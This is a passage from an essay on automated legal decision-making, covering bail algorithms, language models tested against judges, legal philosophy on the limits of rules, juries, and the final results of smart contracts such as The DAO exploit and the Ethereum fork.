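The comparison is fair because the researchers know what all 90 people did. But it only shows which additional people the model would jail. The researchers have to assume that anyone whom even the lenient judge detained would have behaved like similar people who went free, and the judge may have seen something that isn't in the data.

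Later evidence is less favourable to the machines. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, comparisons of algorithms with judges have produced mixed results, and most of the tools courts use are older statistical formulas rather than learned models like Kleinberg's. In one review they cite, six pretrial tools scored 0.64 to 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means that, given one defendant who will miss court and one who will not, a tool rates the first as the higher risk 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In Dane County, the formula would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judges did.

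Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that comparing human and machine decisions is misleading, because automation favours what people can quantify and so changes the nature of the decision. A more accurate bail model would give a judge a better estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, but the judge would still have to decide whether a 30% risk, for example, justifies jailing someone who may lose their job as a result.

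### Would one program be more consistent?

Two people with the same record can get different results because they came before different judges. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a hearing, a magistrate either grants a personal bond, which means release without payment, or sets an amount the person must pay.

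For each magistrate, the researchers built every short decision tree that fitted the magistrate's past decisions about as well as the best one. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions, such as whether the defendant has a pending case. The researchers then set aside the decisions that none of a magistrate's trees could predict, which were 2% to 33% of the magistrate's cases. Trees with at most five questions in a row predicted at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

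That is less impressive than it sounds, because the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, and a "tree" that always predicted refusal would have been right that often overall.

When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of people at random would agree about 71% of the time, so the matched cases were presumably not typical and may exaggerate how often magistrates disagree across all cases. Even so, it clearly mattered which magistrate a young defendant got.

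With a single program, the outcome would no longer depend on which magistrate heard the case, but someone would have to choose which magistrate's rule the program followed. The study compares magistrates' decisions with one another's and with their own past decisions, but not with what defendants did after release. A program that copied one magistrate perfectly would be consistent, but it might misjudge every defendant under 25 in the same way.

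The unpredictable cases also show what such a program would miss. Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of them by hand, and every case involved a recording error, charges from outside the county, or details that came up at the hearing but were not in the data. They don't want to replace the magistrates, and they argue that people must always be available to correct such cases.

### Language models on cases that judges had decided

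Unlike bail tools, which predict behaviour, language models can attempt the legal reasoning itself. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case came from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The experimenters created four versions by varying whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

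Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. They tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like a judge, but none worked.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 against 61 federal judges. In the case, as described in Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a passenger was hurt in a car crash while getting a lift from a friend, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. The experimenters varied where the crash happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law governing that choice was a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the result in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, leaves it to judgement in each case. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every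 time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made plain mistakes about the facts or the law.

This is strong evidence that a language model can apply a stated legal test more reliably than busy judges can. It is weaker evidence about judging in general, because each experiment used variations on a single dispute, and a model that gets one question right will keep giving the same answer. The experiments also defined "correct" as following the formal law. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner suggested that this consistency might be a weakness. He said law students are rigid in the same way and asked whether his listeners would want them to be judges.

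Perhaps most people would not choose the student over a judge, but someone whose opponent is more likeable might. The next section discusses the value of bending rules, but the experiment doesn't show that the judges' departures from the law were wise.

Later studies suggest that models aren't always so dispassionate. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play jurors in controversial criminal cases, and found that they stuck to first impressions and that ideology or affinity swayed their decisions. The design may explain part of the difference from Posner and Saran's results, since each simulated juror had a personal profile to act out. Even so, the result counts against assuming that software is impartial by nature, because an instruction was enough to make these models partial.

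Models also do fairly well with standards. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about what counts as reasonable in law, and found that the models' answers generally tracked the people's. This is useful when a legal question depends on what ordinary people think, though it doesn't show that ordinary people are right.

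Whether different models agree seems to depend on the question. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed with one another much more than models did, even across different model families and prompts. But Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that choosing a model is itself a legal judgement. Lawyers have long argued over whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or an option to perform or pay damages, and Rizner thinks a court that picks a model may be taking a side in that dispute. If so, human discretion has moved to whoever buys the software, and that person doesn't hear the parties.

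### Cheap decisions and who uses them

*We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) promotes automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and "very cheap". Cost is probably the most convincing argument for machines. If appealing to a human tribunal over a $400 grant would cost Ruiz $600 in lost wages and legal help, she would lose money even if she were certain to win. A $20 machine appeal would be worth bringing if her chance of success were above 5% (20 / 400). Her choice may therefore be between a machine and no hearing at all, rather than between a machine and a careful human judge.

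But the other side gets the same saving. Huq acknowledges that automation makes it cheaper for the state to use its powers, so the state may use them more, as Australia did with Robodebt. A company with thousands of doubtful $80 debts might also start pursuing them all.

Suppose a human tribunal hears 1,000 claims a year and gets 10% wrong, making 100 errors. A machine gets 4% wrong but attracts 20,000 claims, so it makes 800. The lower error rate doesn't settle whether the machine is an improvement, because that also depends on who brought the extra 19,000 claims. If they are people like Ruiz who would otherwise have given up, most are better off, because an abandoned good claim is also a wrong result, even though no court counts it. If they are creditors pursuing debts that nobody would otherwise have bothered to collect, the wrong judgments are new harm.

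### One system to test and repair

A city can correct one program in an afternoon, but it may never be sure that a hundred retrained officials all understood. Caputo argues that the cost of oversight also grows more slowly than the number of decisions if agencies can reuse their audits.

Auditors can also test a program in ways they can't test a person. They could give it a thousand invented households, identical except for child support, and see whether its answers change. An official who received those files would soon notice the pattern. In the war crimes experiment, researchers had only 31 judges to divide among four versions of one case.

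The objection is that a shared error reaches everyone. Suppose the clause on child support is easy to misread and affects 1,000 applicants a month. If each of 100 officials has a 10% chance of misreading it, about ten of them will, and about 100 applicants a month will get the wrong answer. If one program decides every case and has the same 10% chance of misreading the clause, there is a 90% chance that no one gets the wrong answer and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of errors is 100 a month either way, but centralising the decision makes failures rarer and much larger.

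The total also depends on how long the mistake lasts:

expected wrong decisions = chance of misreading × people affected per month × months until correction

If the officials' separate misreadings last a year on average, the result is 0.1 × 1,000 × 12 = 1,200. A program corrected after two months gives only 200, but one whose error lasts 52 months, roughly as long as Robodebt, gives 5,200. Central correction is therefore an advantage only if it happens quickly enough, which in this example means within a year. A department that ignores evidence it already has loses that advantage and can do worse than the separate officials would have.

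Updates are a further risk, because a supplier that changes the program may in effect change the law for everyone overnight. Caputo proposes that if an update is significant enough to amend the rule the system applies, the agency should have to go through the legal process for changing a rule. It would be hard to tell in advance which updates qualify, particularly with a learned model, where a small change in training can affect cases nobody thought to test.

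### From deciding first to deciding finally

The best argument for making a program's decisions final is that human review can make an accurate system worse. By the formula in the previous section, if a program gets 1% of cases wrong, a person who checks every file improves the results only if they catch wrong decisions at more than 99 times the rate at which they overturn right ones, which few people could do.

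Appeals can do harm too, depending on who brings them. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines that a machine correctly gives some students low grades and that mostly wealthy parents complain. If reviewers give in, the error rate rises. He would rather have courts and regulators examine the whole system than rely on individual appeals.

His example shows that bad appeals do harm, but it doesn't justify having no appeals. A city can limit appeals to people who bring new evidence or point to a mistake of law. That rule would allow an appeal based on Ruiz's pay slips but not one based only on a wealthy parent's displeasure.

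A second program could decide appeals cheaply. If two programs each got 4% of cases wrong and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of cases, or 16 in 10,000. But models tend to give the same answers, as *Generative Gap Filling* found, and they may make the same mistakes. If the second program shared three-quarters of the first one's errors, 300 of the original 400 errors in 10,000 cases would remain even if everyone appealed. Both programs would also use the same wage record, so a mistake in it could affect both decisions.

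Volokh's idea of promotion doesn't settle the matter either, because a human trial judge decides cases without supervision, but the loser can still appeal. Volokh does go on to imagine AI judges at the highest level, where no appeal would be possible. Most lawyers who have considered the question stop well short of that. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes an event where the panellists agreed that language models should not be the final arbiter of a legal dispute, although several thought them useful to lawyers. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said that even if a decision came down to tossing a coin, he would want a person to toss it, because others could then dispute the result.

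The argument that a program's errors can be corrected centrally counts against making its decisions final. It assumes that when the program turns out to be wrong, someone has the power to say so and reopen its old decisions. If its refusals were strictly final, the city could fix a faulty loop before next winter but could not pay the people the program had already refused.

As a compromise, the city could make the result final for the applicant but let an independent auditor order the city to rerun past decisions. That would correct errors caused by the faulty loop, the bad formula and the misread ordinance, which affect everyone in the same position. It would not correct the payroll clerk's mistaken entry of $2,800, because in that version of the case the program works properly and would give the same answer again. Ruiz is most likely to notice that mistake, but she would have no right to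 a hearing.

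## What do judges and juries do that executing rules does not?

Ana Ruiz would want a hearing to show that a payroll clerk had mistyped her wages, but a better wage database would also fix that error. Defenders of human courts usually make a stronger claim, that judges and juries do things no program can do by executing rules, even with perfect data. A judge can decide what a rule means in a case nobody foresaw, make an exception to it, or abandon a line of precedent after hearing an argument. A jury can refuse to apply the law. Some of these are abilities that a program might acquire, but others depend on who is deciding, so better software would not supply them.

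### McCarthy's question

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, once asked Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?" By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions, and he was alarmed at how readily they confided in it. He called McCarthy's question obscene in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

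Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions but argued that they "ought not be given such tasks", though people often remember him as saying that computers can't judge. He gives two reasons in the passage, which *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reprints. Even computers' correct decisions would rest "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept", and nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom.

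The second reason would no longer hold if someone built a wise computer, but the first still would. McCarthy's draft review of the book conflated the two by treating the book as a claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he saw no way to set an upper bound on how intelligent a computer could become. He argued that a computer would learn from a different experience of the world than people do, so its intelligence would stay alien to some human affairs.

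McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, offered the counterexample of people who can neither see nor hear but develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. Their example shows that understanding people doesn't require sight or hearing, but it shows less about computers, because a deafblind child still gets hungry, depends on a parent and will one day die. Language models complicate the argument in a way neither McCarthy nor Weizenbaum discussed, since they learn from what people have written about hunger, parents and death. How far reading can replace experience is still disputed.

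McCarthy also thought that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the assumptions are at fault, not rationality itself. That is a fair description of Robodebt. But somebody has to be able to challenge the assumptions, and Weizenbaum worried about this in a 1972 article. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes his warning that if no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it.

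Ten years later, McCarthy was more modest about what programs would come to understand. In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), he still set no limit on their understanding, but he called this "just an opinion" and compared the dispute to one about whether humanity would ever travel to other galaxies. He worried less about misplaced trust, because he expected that if people put too much faith in some expert system, the error would be "rudely corrected". But the Post Office first prosecuted people using Horizon data in 2000, and the Court of Appeal did not quash Seema Misra's conviction until 2021.

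### No vehicles in the park

The best-known argument about the limits of rules comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who set it out in 1958 and developed it in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by an area of doubt. He argued that the doubt exists because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and haven't decided what they want in an unforeseen case until it arises. Whoever banned vehicles wanted a quiet, safe park, but had probably never considered how much quiet to give up for the pleasure of a child in a toy car.

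Suppose a city puts a camera at the park gate and has a program send the fines. One programmer might define "vehicle" as a car, van, lorry or motorcycle, while another might define it as anything with wheels and a motor.

| At the gate | Listed types | Wheels and a motor |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery van | Fine | Fine |
| Ambulance answering a call | Fine | Fine |
| Electric wheelchair | No fine | Fine |
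| Child's electric toy car | No fine | Fine |
| Working army lorry, brought in as a war memorial | Fine | Fine |

Both programs return an answer in every case, and neither indicates when the rule doesn't settle the case. It is still unclear whether the rule covers wheelchairs, but a programmer decided the matter, perhaps without noticing, before any wheelchair user reached the gate.

The army lorry example comes from Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor who replied to Hart in the same year. A lorry is clearly a vehicle, yet it seems odd to say that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that people rely on what a rule is for even in apparently easy cases. If he was right, no list of types could be safe, because even a type that clearly belongs on the list might need an exception.

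Programs can execute a good deal of law. *Logical Judges Challenge Human Judges on the Strange Case of B.C.-Valjean* (2020) reports that researchers got a significant portion of the British Nationality Act 1981 running on a small microcomputer. But the Act requires an applicant for naturalisation to be "of good character", and someone has to tell such a program whether the applicant meets that requirement.

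Open texture is a serious objection to fixed rules but a much weaker one to language models. A current model can take into account that the van is an ambulance and what the rule is for, and let it through. Models' judgements of what is reasonable also tend to match people's, as the previous section described. But Hart thought that judges in doubtful cases choose an answer, much as a legislator would, rather than discover one that already existed. On that view, a model that gives a sensible answer about the toy car has made a small piece of law, and the answer being sensible doesn't show that anyone authorised the model to make it.

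### When the rule is clear and the result is wrong

Aristotle was concerned with a different failure, in which the words are clear but give a bad result. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he observed that laws have to be general, though some matters can't be covered correctly by a general rule. When a rule handles a case badly, equity means correcting it to what the lawmaker would have said if present. He compared equity to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

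Suppose the heating ordinance counts all wages paid in the month before an application. Ruiz's employer underpaid her by $250 in the autumn and pays her the difference in December, which brings her wages for that month to $2,050. The ordinance is clear, the record is correct, and the program applies the rule perfectly. It refuses her because she received in December money she was owed and needed in the autumn. If anyone had asked the council about late wages, it would surely have excluded them.

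A language model could probably work that out. But a city official who did would usually have no power to pay the grant, and neither would the model unless somebody authorized it to. There are good reasons to be sparing with that power. Exceptions tend to go to applicants who tell their stories well, and once people learn that a system makes exceptions, they will look for the words that trigger them.

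Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant. This doesn't show that models can't do equity, because a defendant's likeability isn't a fact that the lawmaker overlooked, and Aristotle gave no reason to bend a rule for it. An experiment on equity would vary something like Ruiz's late wages.

### Settled precedents

In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977), Anthony D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, tried to isolate what human judges add by supposing that they weren't needed to find the law. He imagined that scholars had made the law completely determinable, so that the same facts always led to the same result. Researchers would code the facts of every reported case, along with who won. A computer would then use regression, a statistical method for fitting a pattern to data, to work out whether a new set of facts looked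 more like cases that plaintiffs had won or lost. It would print a score between −1 and 1, and the plaintiff would win if the score was positive.

D'Amato wondered whether "human judgment" might just be a polite name for bias, as when a judge unconsciously favours deferential litigants. But he accepted that his computer would freeze the law, because judges develop the common law by deciding cases in new ways and the computer's decisions would only reflect old ones. As a safeguard, a higher court could review every case scoring between −0.05 and 0.05, where the precedents were almost evenly balanced.

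One of his own examples shows the weakness of that safeguard. In *Wilcox v. Wilcox* (1965), a passenger sued over a car crash in Nebraska, whose law made it hard for passengers to sue drivers. Everyone involved, including the insurer, was based in Wisconsin. Wisconsin's supreme court overruled a long line of cases that applied the law of the place where the accident happened, because it saw no reason for Nebraska to have an interest in the case. If D'Amato's computer had decided the case the day before that ruling, the precedents would have given the passenger a strongly negative score, perhaps −0.9. No higher court would have reviewed the decision, because the score measures how settled a rule is, not whether it is a good one.

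D'Amato saw the difficulty and suggested a second score for public policy. A human court would make the final decision on it, because public policy is "a matter of weight, not a matter of fact". He also doubted that the Wisconsin court had been right. The insurer may have set its premiums expecting Nebraska's rule to apply, in which case the court changed the law at the expense of someone who had relied on it. A legislature can avoid this by changing the law only for the future. That is a good reason to leave insurance rules to legislatures, but it is less help to people whose problems legislatures rarely address.

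A language model isn't tied to past outcomes in this way. It could write a persuasive opinion overruling every Wisconsin precedent if asked. Freezing is therefore also mainly a fault of older methods, though a model that can overrule precedents raises Hart's problem of authority on a larger scale.

### Taking part in the decision

In "The Forms and Limits of Adjudication", published posthumously in 1978, Fuller argued that each way of settling things gives people a different way to take part. Voters vote, parties to a contract bargain, and parties to adjudication present evidence and reasoned arguments that the decision has to respond to. He thought that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys the integrity of adjudication. He was describing what adjudication is, so evidence that a program gets more cases right without a hearing would not refute him.

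The city's program gives Ruiz no way to argue her case. D'Amato's computer would let her dispute the facts before a jury, but not how those facts should count. D'Amato didn't expect litigants to feel dehumanised, since all the "drama" would be in establishing the facts. But someone whose only complaint is that late wages shouldn't count would have nothing to dispute at that stage.

A language model can at least read Ruiz's argument, and researchers could test whether the argument affects the result as it should. They could give the model the same file several times, with a good argument, a bad argument or none, and check that only the good one changes the result. A model that passed would meet much of what Fuller asked for. If a planted phrase changed the result, the model would be responding to Ruiz's wording rather than her argument.

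Daily Journal's *Algorithms and the persuadable judge* points out that litigants don't know what data an algorithm learned from, so they can't tell which aspects of their case it considered. At a hearing, a judge's questions show a lawyer what is troubling the judge, and the lawyer can address it. A model could be set up to ask questions too, but they would help only if they reflected what drove its answer.

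### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

Judges quoted by Village Magazine describe meeting after a case to discuss what they think and why. "We can't have a room of robots doing that," one said. That is out of date as a claim about ability, since several models can already criticise one another's drafts. But judges, unlike the models, are responsible for what they decide. A judge who rules that late wages don't count as income signs the ruling, tells the next applicant what to expect and risks having a higher court reverse it by name.

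Courts generally protect judges from being questioned by litigants about their decisions. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court said that nobody should examine an official's mental processes in reaching a decision, just as nobody could examine a judge's. Litigants can question a judge's reasoning before the decision, when the judge tries out views on the lawyers in court, or indirectly afterwards, through an appeal. A model could take part in both, but it has no career, reputation or conscience to suffer if its reasons turn out to be bad, so those consequences have to fall on whoever chose to use it.

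Ebrahimi Afrouzi regards the lack of valid grounds for an AI judge's decisions as a conceptual problem that no advance in computer science would solve. But the objection depends on how the system works. If engineers could show that a program reached its results through legal reasons, the objection would no longer apply to it, though Weizenbaum's still would.

"Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019), by the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, argues that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to be judged. A juror in a theft trial could one day be the defendant, or the defendant's mother, but software never could, however accurate it is and however it is designed. D'Amato, drawing on Weizenbaum, made the related point that a computer programmed to stop people disconnecting its memory would still not share the fear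 of someone on trial for their life.

This argument seems strong for criminal punishment and weak for a $400 heating grant, where few applicants would care whether the official might one day need the same help. It also fits judges rather badly, though jurors come closer to what it requires. The judges who sentenced subpostmasters were unlikely ever to run a post office, and D'Amato noted a public belief that judges can't free themselves from their privileged place in society.

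### The jury

In an English or American jury trial, the judge explains the law, and lay jurors, usually twelve in serious criminal cases, decide what happened and whether it amounts to the crime charged. They normally give no reasons. The best arguments for human decision therefore conflict, because juries share the community's risks more than any other decision-maker but explain their decisions least. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that jurors need not give reasons, but that the accused must be able to understand the verdict, for example from the questions the judge put to the jury.

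For their book *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials what verdict they would have given. Judge and jury agreed in about 78% of cases. The jury was more lenient in 19% and harsher in 3%. The researchers thought that jurors' sympathies mattered mostly when the evidence was close, because jurors were then free to act on them. The study can't show who was right, because neither the judges' opinions nor the verdicts are a reliable record of the truth.

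Twelve jurors together are less likely to be wrong than one, but only if their mistakes are independent. Jurors in a Horizon trial all saw the same false shortfall and heard that the system was reliable. Juries therefore gave the subpostmasters little protection from a false record that nobody in court could disprove.

The jury differs from a program most in its power to acquit. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead after they preached in the street. The court fined the jurors and jailed those who would not pay. One of them, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment, and Chief Justice Vaughan established that a court could not punish jurors for their verdict. In the United States, prosecutors still can't appeal against a jury's acquittal, even if it is plainly wrong. Since 2005, England has allowed retrials for some of the most serious crimes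 if there is new and compelling evidence.

An acquittal is one of the few decisions that is already final, or very nearly final. This finality only favours the defendant, because a conviction can be appealed. Jurors also decide a single case and set no precedent. If a program's refusals of benefits were final, that finality would apply across every case it handled and would work against the claimant.

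In jury nullification, jurors who object to a law or its punishment acquit someone they believe is guilty. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings or more from a house carried the death penalty. Juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings, even when they were obviously worth far more. They deliberately gave the rule a false input because the true value would have led to a death sentence. In the 1850s, some juries in the northern United States refused to convict people who had helped others escape from slavery.

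Other juries used the same power to protect murderers. In September 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit Roy Bryant and J. W. Milam of killing Emmett Till, a 14-year-old black boy. A few months later the two men told a magazine they had killed him, but the acquittal protected them from another murder trial. There is no obvious way to prevent that verdict and keep the 39-shilling ones, because any official who could overrule it could also overrule them.

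D'Amato thought criminal trials the worst place to begin using computers, partly because jury nullification is a safeguard that a computer "which must follow the law" could never provide. That is no longer quite true, because a developer could train a language model to acquit when a conviction would be unjust. But the developer, or the government that bought the model, would then be deciding which laws the model could refuse to apply. A jury's refusal is valuable because it comes from people whom the government doesn't employ and can't retrain. If a court's model began acquitting people under an unpopular statute, the ministry responsible would probably treat the acquittals as a fault to be fixed.

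### Do people think machine judges are fair?

People's views of fairness matter partly because people are more willing to accept a court's decision when they think it treated them fairly. D'Amato expected this to favour computers, since the public might see them as more impartial than judges, but experiments so far mostly suggest the opposite.

In "Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments in which people read about legal proceedings led by either a human or an AI judge. On average, participants rated the human judge's proceedings as fairer. The researchers also varied whether the litigant had a hearing and whether the decision was easy to interpret. Both features raised the AI judge's ratings, and an AI judge who offered both could seem as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

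More surprisingly, the gap seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that litigants couldn't express their views or that the AI wouldn't understand them. If so, most participants objected because they thought the AI would do a worse job, not on Fuller's or Weizenbaum's grounds. Evidence that it did a better job might change their minds.

"Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms" (2023), by Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,822 people and a separate analysis that added further participants, for a total of 3,039. Participants recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. Trust in the algorithm was especially low for emotionally complex cases, compared with technically complex ones. In a 2024 survey by Dovilė Barysė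 and Roee Sarel, people generally thought it fairer for courts to use algorithms to gather information than to use them in later stages, such as choosing the outcome.

These ratings came from people with nothing at stake who were reacting to imagined cases, and people's expectations of AI have probably changed since. A deeper problem with using such ratings to design a court is that they can rise even when people gain no influence over the decision. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some participants comment on a decision only after it had been made. These participants still rated the procedure as fairer than did those who had no chance to comment. A city could therefore improve its program's ratings by adding a comment box and ignoring what people write in it, without making Ruiz any better able to correct her wages.

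### What human courts deliver in practice

A sceptic can accept the case for human judgement and reply that courts seldom provide it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect evidence that judges use much simpler methods than they claim. Bail judges say they weigh pending charges, criminal history, employment and local ties, but a 1975 study found that they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment with judges deciding bail, a two-factor rule best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. American federal courts appear to rely on two factors when deciding whether consumers will confuse two trademarks, although their tests include as many as thirteen.

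Such studies don't quite prove that judges ignore everything else. A prosecutor's recommendation may already reflect the defendant's record and local ties. If so, it would predict the outcome well even if the judge considered each of them separately. Still, the findings weaken the argument that people should decide because only they can attend to the whole case.

In a more troubling example, Harris County, Texas, used a rigid schedule for minor offences that tied release on bail to the ability to pay, according to Manchanda and colleagues, before a court settlement in 2019. A federal appeals court found in 2018 that hearings there often lasted seconds and that officials told the people arrested not to speak. The officials were executing a rule, and the people arrested had none of the participation Fuller describes.

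The settlement gave magistrates more discretion, and they now hear from a prosecutor and a public defender in the more serious of these cases. That discretion also led to inconsistency. Magistrates generally gave weight to age, past warrants and certain types of charge, but they differed so much in how much weight they gave each, and in what else they considered, that a model trained on one magistrate's decisions predicted another's poorly. The hearings did matter in some of the cases that no simple rule could predict.

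Juries are even rarer. The Pew Research Center counted about 72,000 defendants in US federal criminal cases in the year to September 2022. Nearly 90% pleaded guilty, about 2% went to trial, and 290 people were acquitted. Many subpostmasters also pleaded guilty, so no jury heard the evidence against them.

The sceptic is right that we should compare real courts with real programs. If the alternative to the software is an official who tells Ruiz not to speak, she gains nothing from the official being human. But the Harris County courts failed by their own standard, which required a hearing, and the people held there used that standard to get the practice changed. The Court of Appeal quashed the subpostmasters' convictions for a similar reason, that a fair trial had been impossible. A program that refuses Ruiz without a hearing has met its specification, so anyone who thinks she deserved one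 has to rely on a standard outside the specification.

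## What happens when the parties agree that the software's result is final?

Ana Ruiz never agreed that the result of the city's program would be final, but other people do accept a program's result before they trade, invest or play a match. They can't easily object later that nobody gave the software authority. These agreements work well for routine results, but after a spectacular error, somebody usually tries to undo the result anyway, and sometimes succeeds.

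### Smart contracts and "code is law"

A smart contract is a program that controls a digital asset and transfers it when certain conditions occur. It runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep identical copies of so that no single company can alter it. Rodrigues (2019), in *Law and the Blockchain*, gives the example of a program that pays someone nine ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) if the Dow Jones share index reaches 30,000. The program can hold the nine ether from the start, so the loser cannot refuse to pay.

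The program can't look up the index itself. It relies on an "oracle", a data source named in the code, and if the oracle wrongly reports 30,000, the program pays. *The Limits of Code Deference* (Hinkes, 2021) mentions an oracle failure in March 2020 that cost more than $8 million at MakerDAO, a lending system. Bad data is as much of a problem on a blockchain as in a benefits office, and it may be harder to correct because people usually can't change or pause a smart contract once it is running.

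Blockchain enthusiasts say "code is law" to mean that whatever the program does is the correct result. Lawrence Lessig, the American law professor who made the phrase famous in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), instead used it to argue that software controls what people can do online much as laws do, so the public should care who writes it and which values it serves. A website that requires real names, for example, restricts anonymity even if no legislature has voted to. Lessig was warning about this power, and his argument gives no reason to accept a program's mistakes.

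### The DAO

The DAO ("decentralized autonomous organization") was an investment fund made of smart contracts on Ethereum, with no directors and no legal registration. In spring 2016 it raised ether worth about $150 million from people who would vote on how to invest it. Under its terms, as quoted by Hinkes, the code contained the whole agreement, and any explanation in English was "merely offered for educational purposes". Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights* quotes a warning that people who did not understand or accept the terms should not buy in.

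Investors could leave by moving their share into a new, smaller fund. The flaw was that The DAO sent out the ether before updating its record of what it owed. In outline, for an investor with 100 ether:

1. The investor asks to withdraw.
2. The DAO sends 100 ether to a program that the investor controls.
3. Before The DAO records the payment, the investor's program asks again.
4. The record still shows 100 ether owing, so The DAO pays another 100.

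Horizon's Callendar Square fault also let the same transfer go through twice, but the clerk there was an innocent user. Someone deliberately exploited The DAO's flaw on 17 June 2016 and took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. Morris (2016) put the loss at more than $60 million and Hinkes at about $50 million. Ether's price fell sharply that day, which probably explains the difference.

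An open letter, supposedly from the taker, soon appeared online. The writer claimed to have studied the code, found a feature that rewarded withdrawals with extra ether, and "rightfully claimed" the money. CryptoCoinsNews reported that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thought the letter's digital signature looked wrong. The letter may therefore have been a hoax, but its argument is worth considering either way.

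If the code was the whole agreement, the argument is hard to answer. The faulty loop in the heating grant program was a mistake because it didn't follow the office's rule. The DAO's terms left no separate rule to compare the code with, so strictly speaking the code could not contain a mistake. Anyone who calls the withdrawal theft has to rely on something outside the code, such as what investors thought the withdrawal feature was for.

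Investors used a website that hid the code, and nobody had to read the code or even click "I agree". Hinkes thinks a court would therefore probably ask what a reasonable investor would have understood from everything the promoters published.

Ethereum's defenders didn't treat the code as final either. Hacking Distributed (2016) reported that a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the remaining ether, originally worth about $100 million, to a safer place. The code processed their withdrawals the same way as the taker's, and the only difference was that the rescuers intended to give the money back.

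### Who reversed the result

The DAO's rules locked the stolen ether in a new fund for several weeks, which gave people time to act. On the day of the theft, the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum, proposed new software that would block withdrawals of that ether (*Critical update re DAO vulnerability*, 2016). Developers abandoned the plan after researchers showed that attackers could use the change to clog the network. The remaining option was a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's own rules that would move the stolen ether.

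In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that no single body could make the decision. The foundation set the default in its software by a vote of ether holders, with one vote per ether. An opinion piece in Bitcoin Magazine objected that voting closed in less than 24 hours and that several people at the foundation owned a stake in The DAO.

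The fork took place on 20 July. According to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016), it moved about 12 million ether into a program from which investors could reclaim their money, and roughly 85% of miners, who ran the computers that extended the record, adopted it. Some of the others continued the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, where the taker's withdrawal still counts. Two versions of the "final" result therefore exist, and most people use the one that people intervened to change.

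Whoever could persuade enough miners, exchanges and users to run different software had always had final authority. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, objected to using that authority. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, he pointed out that the attack was on one fund that ran on Ethereum, not on Ethereum itself.

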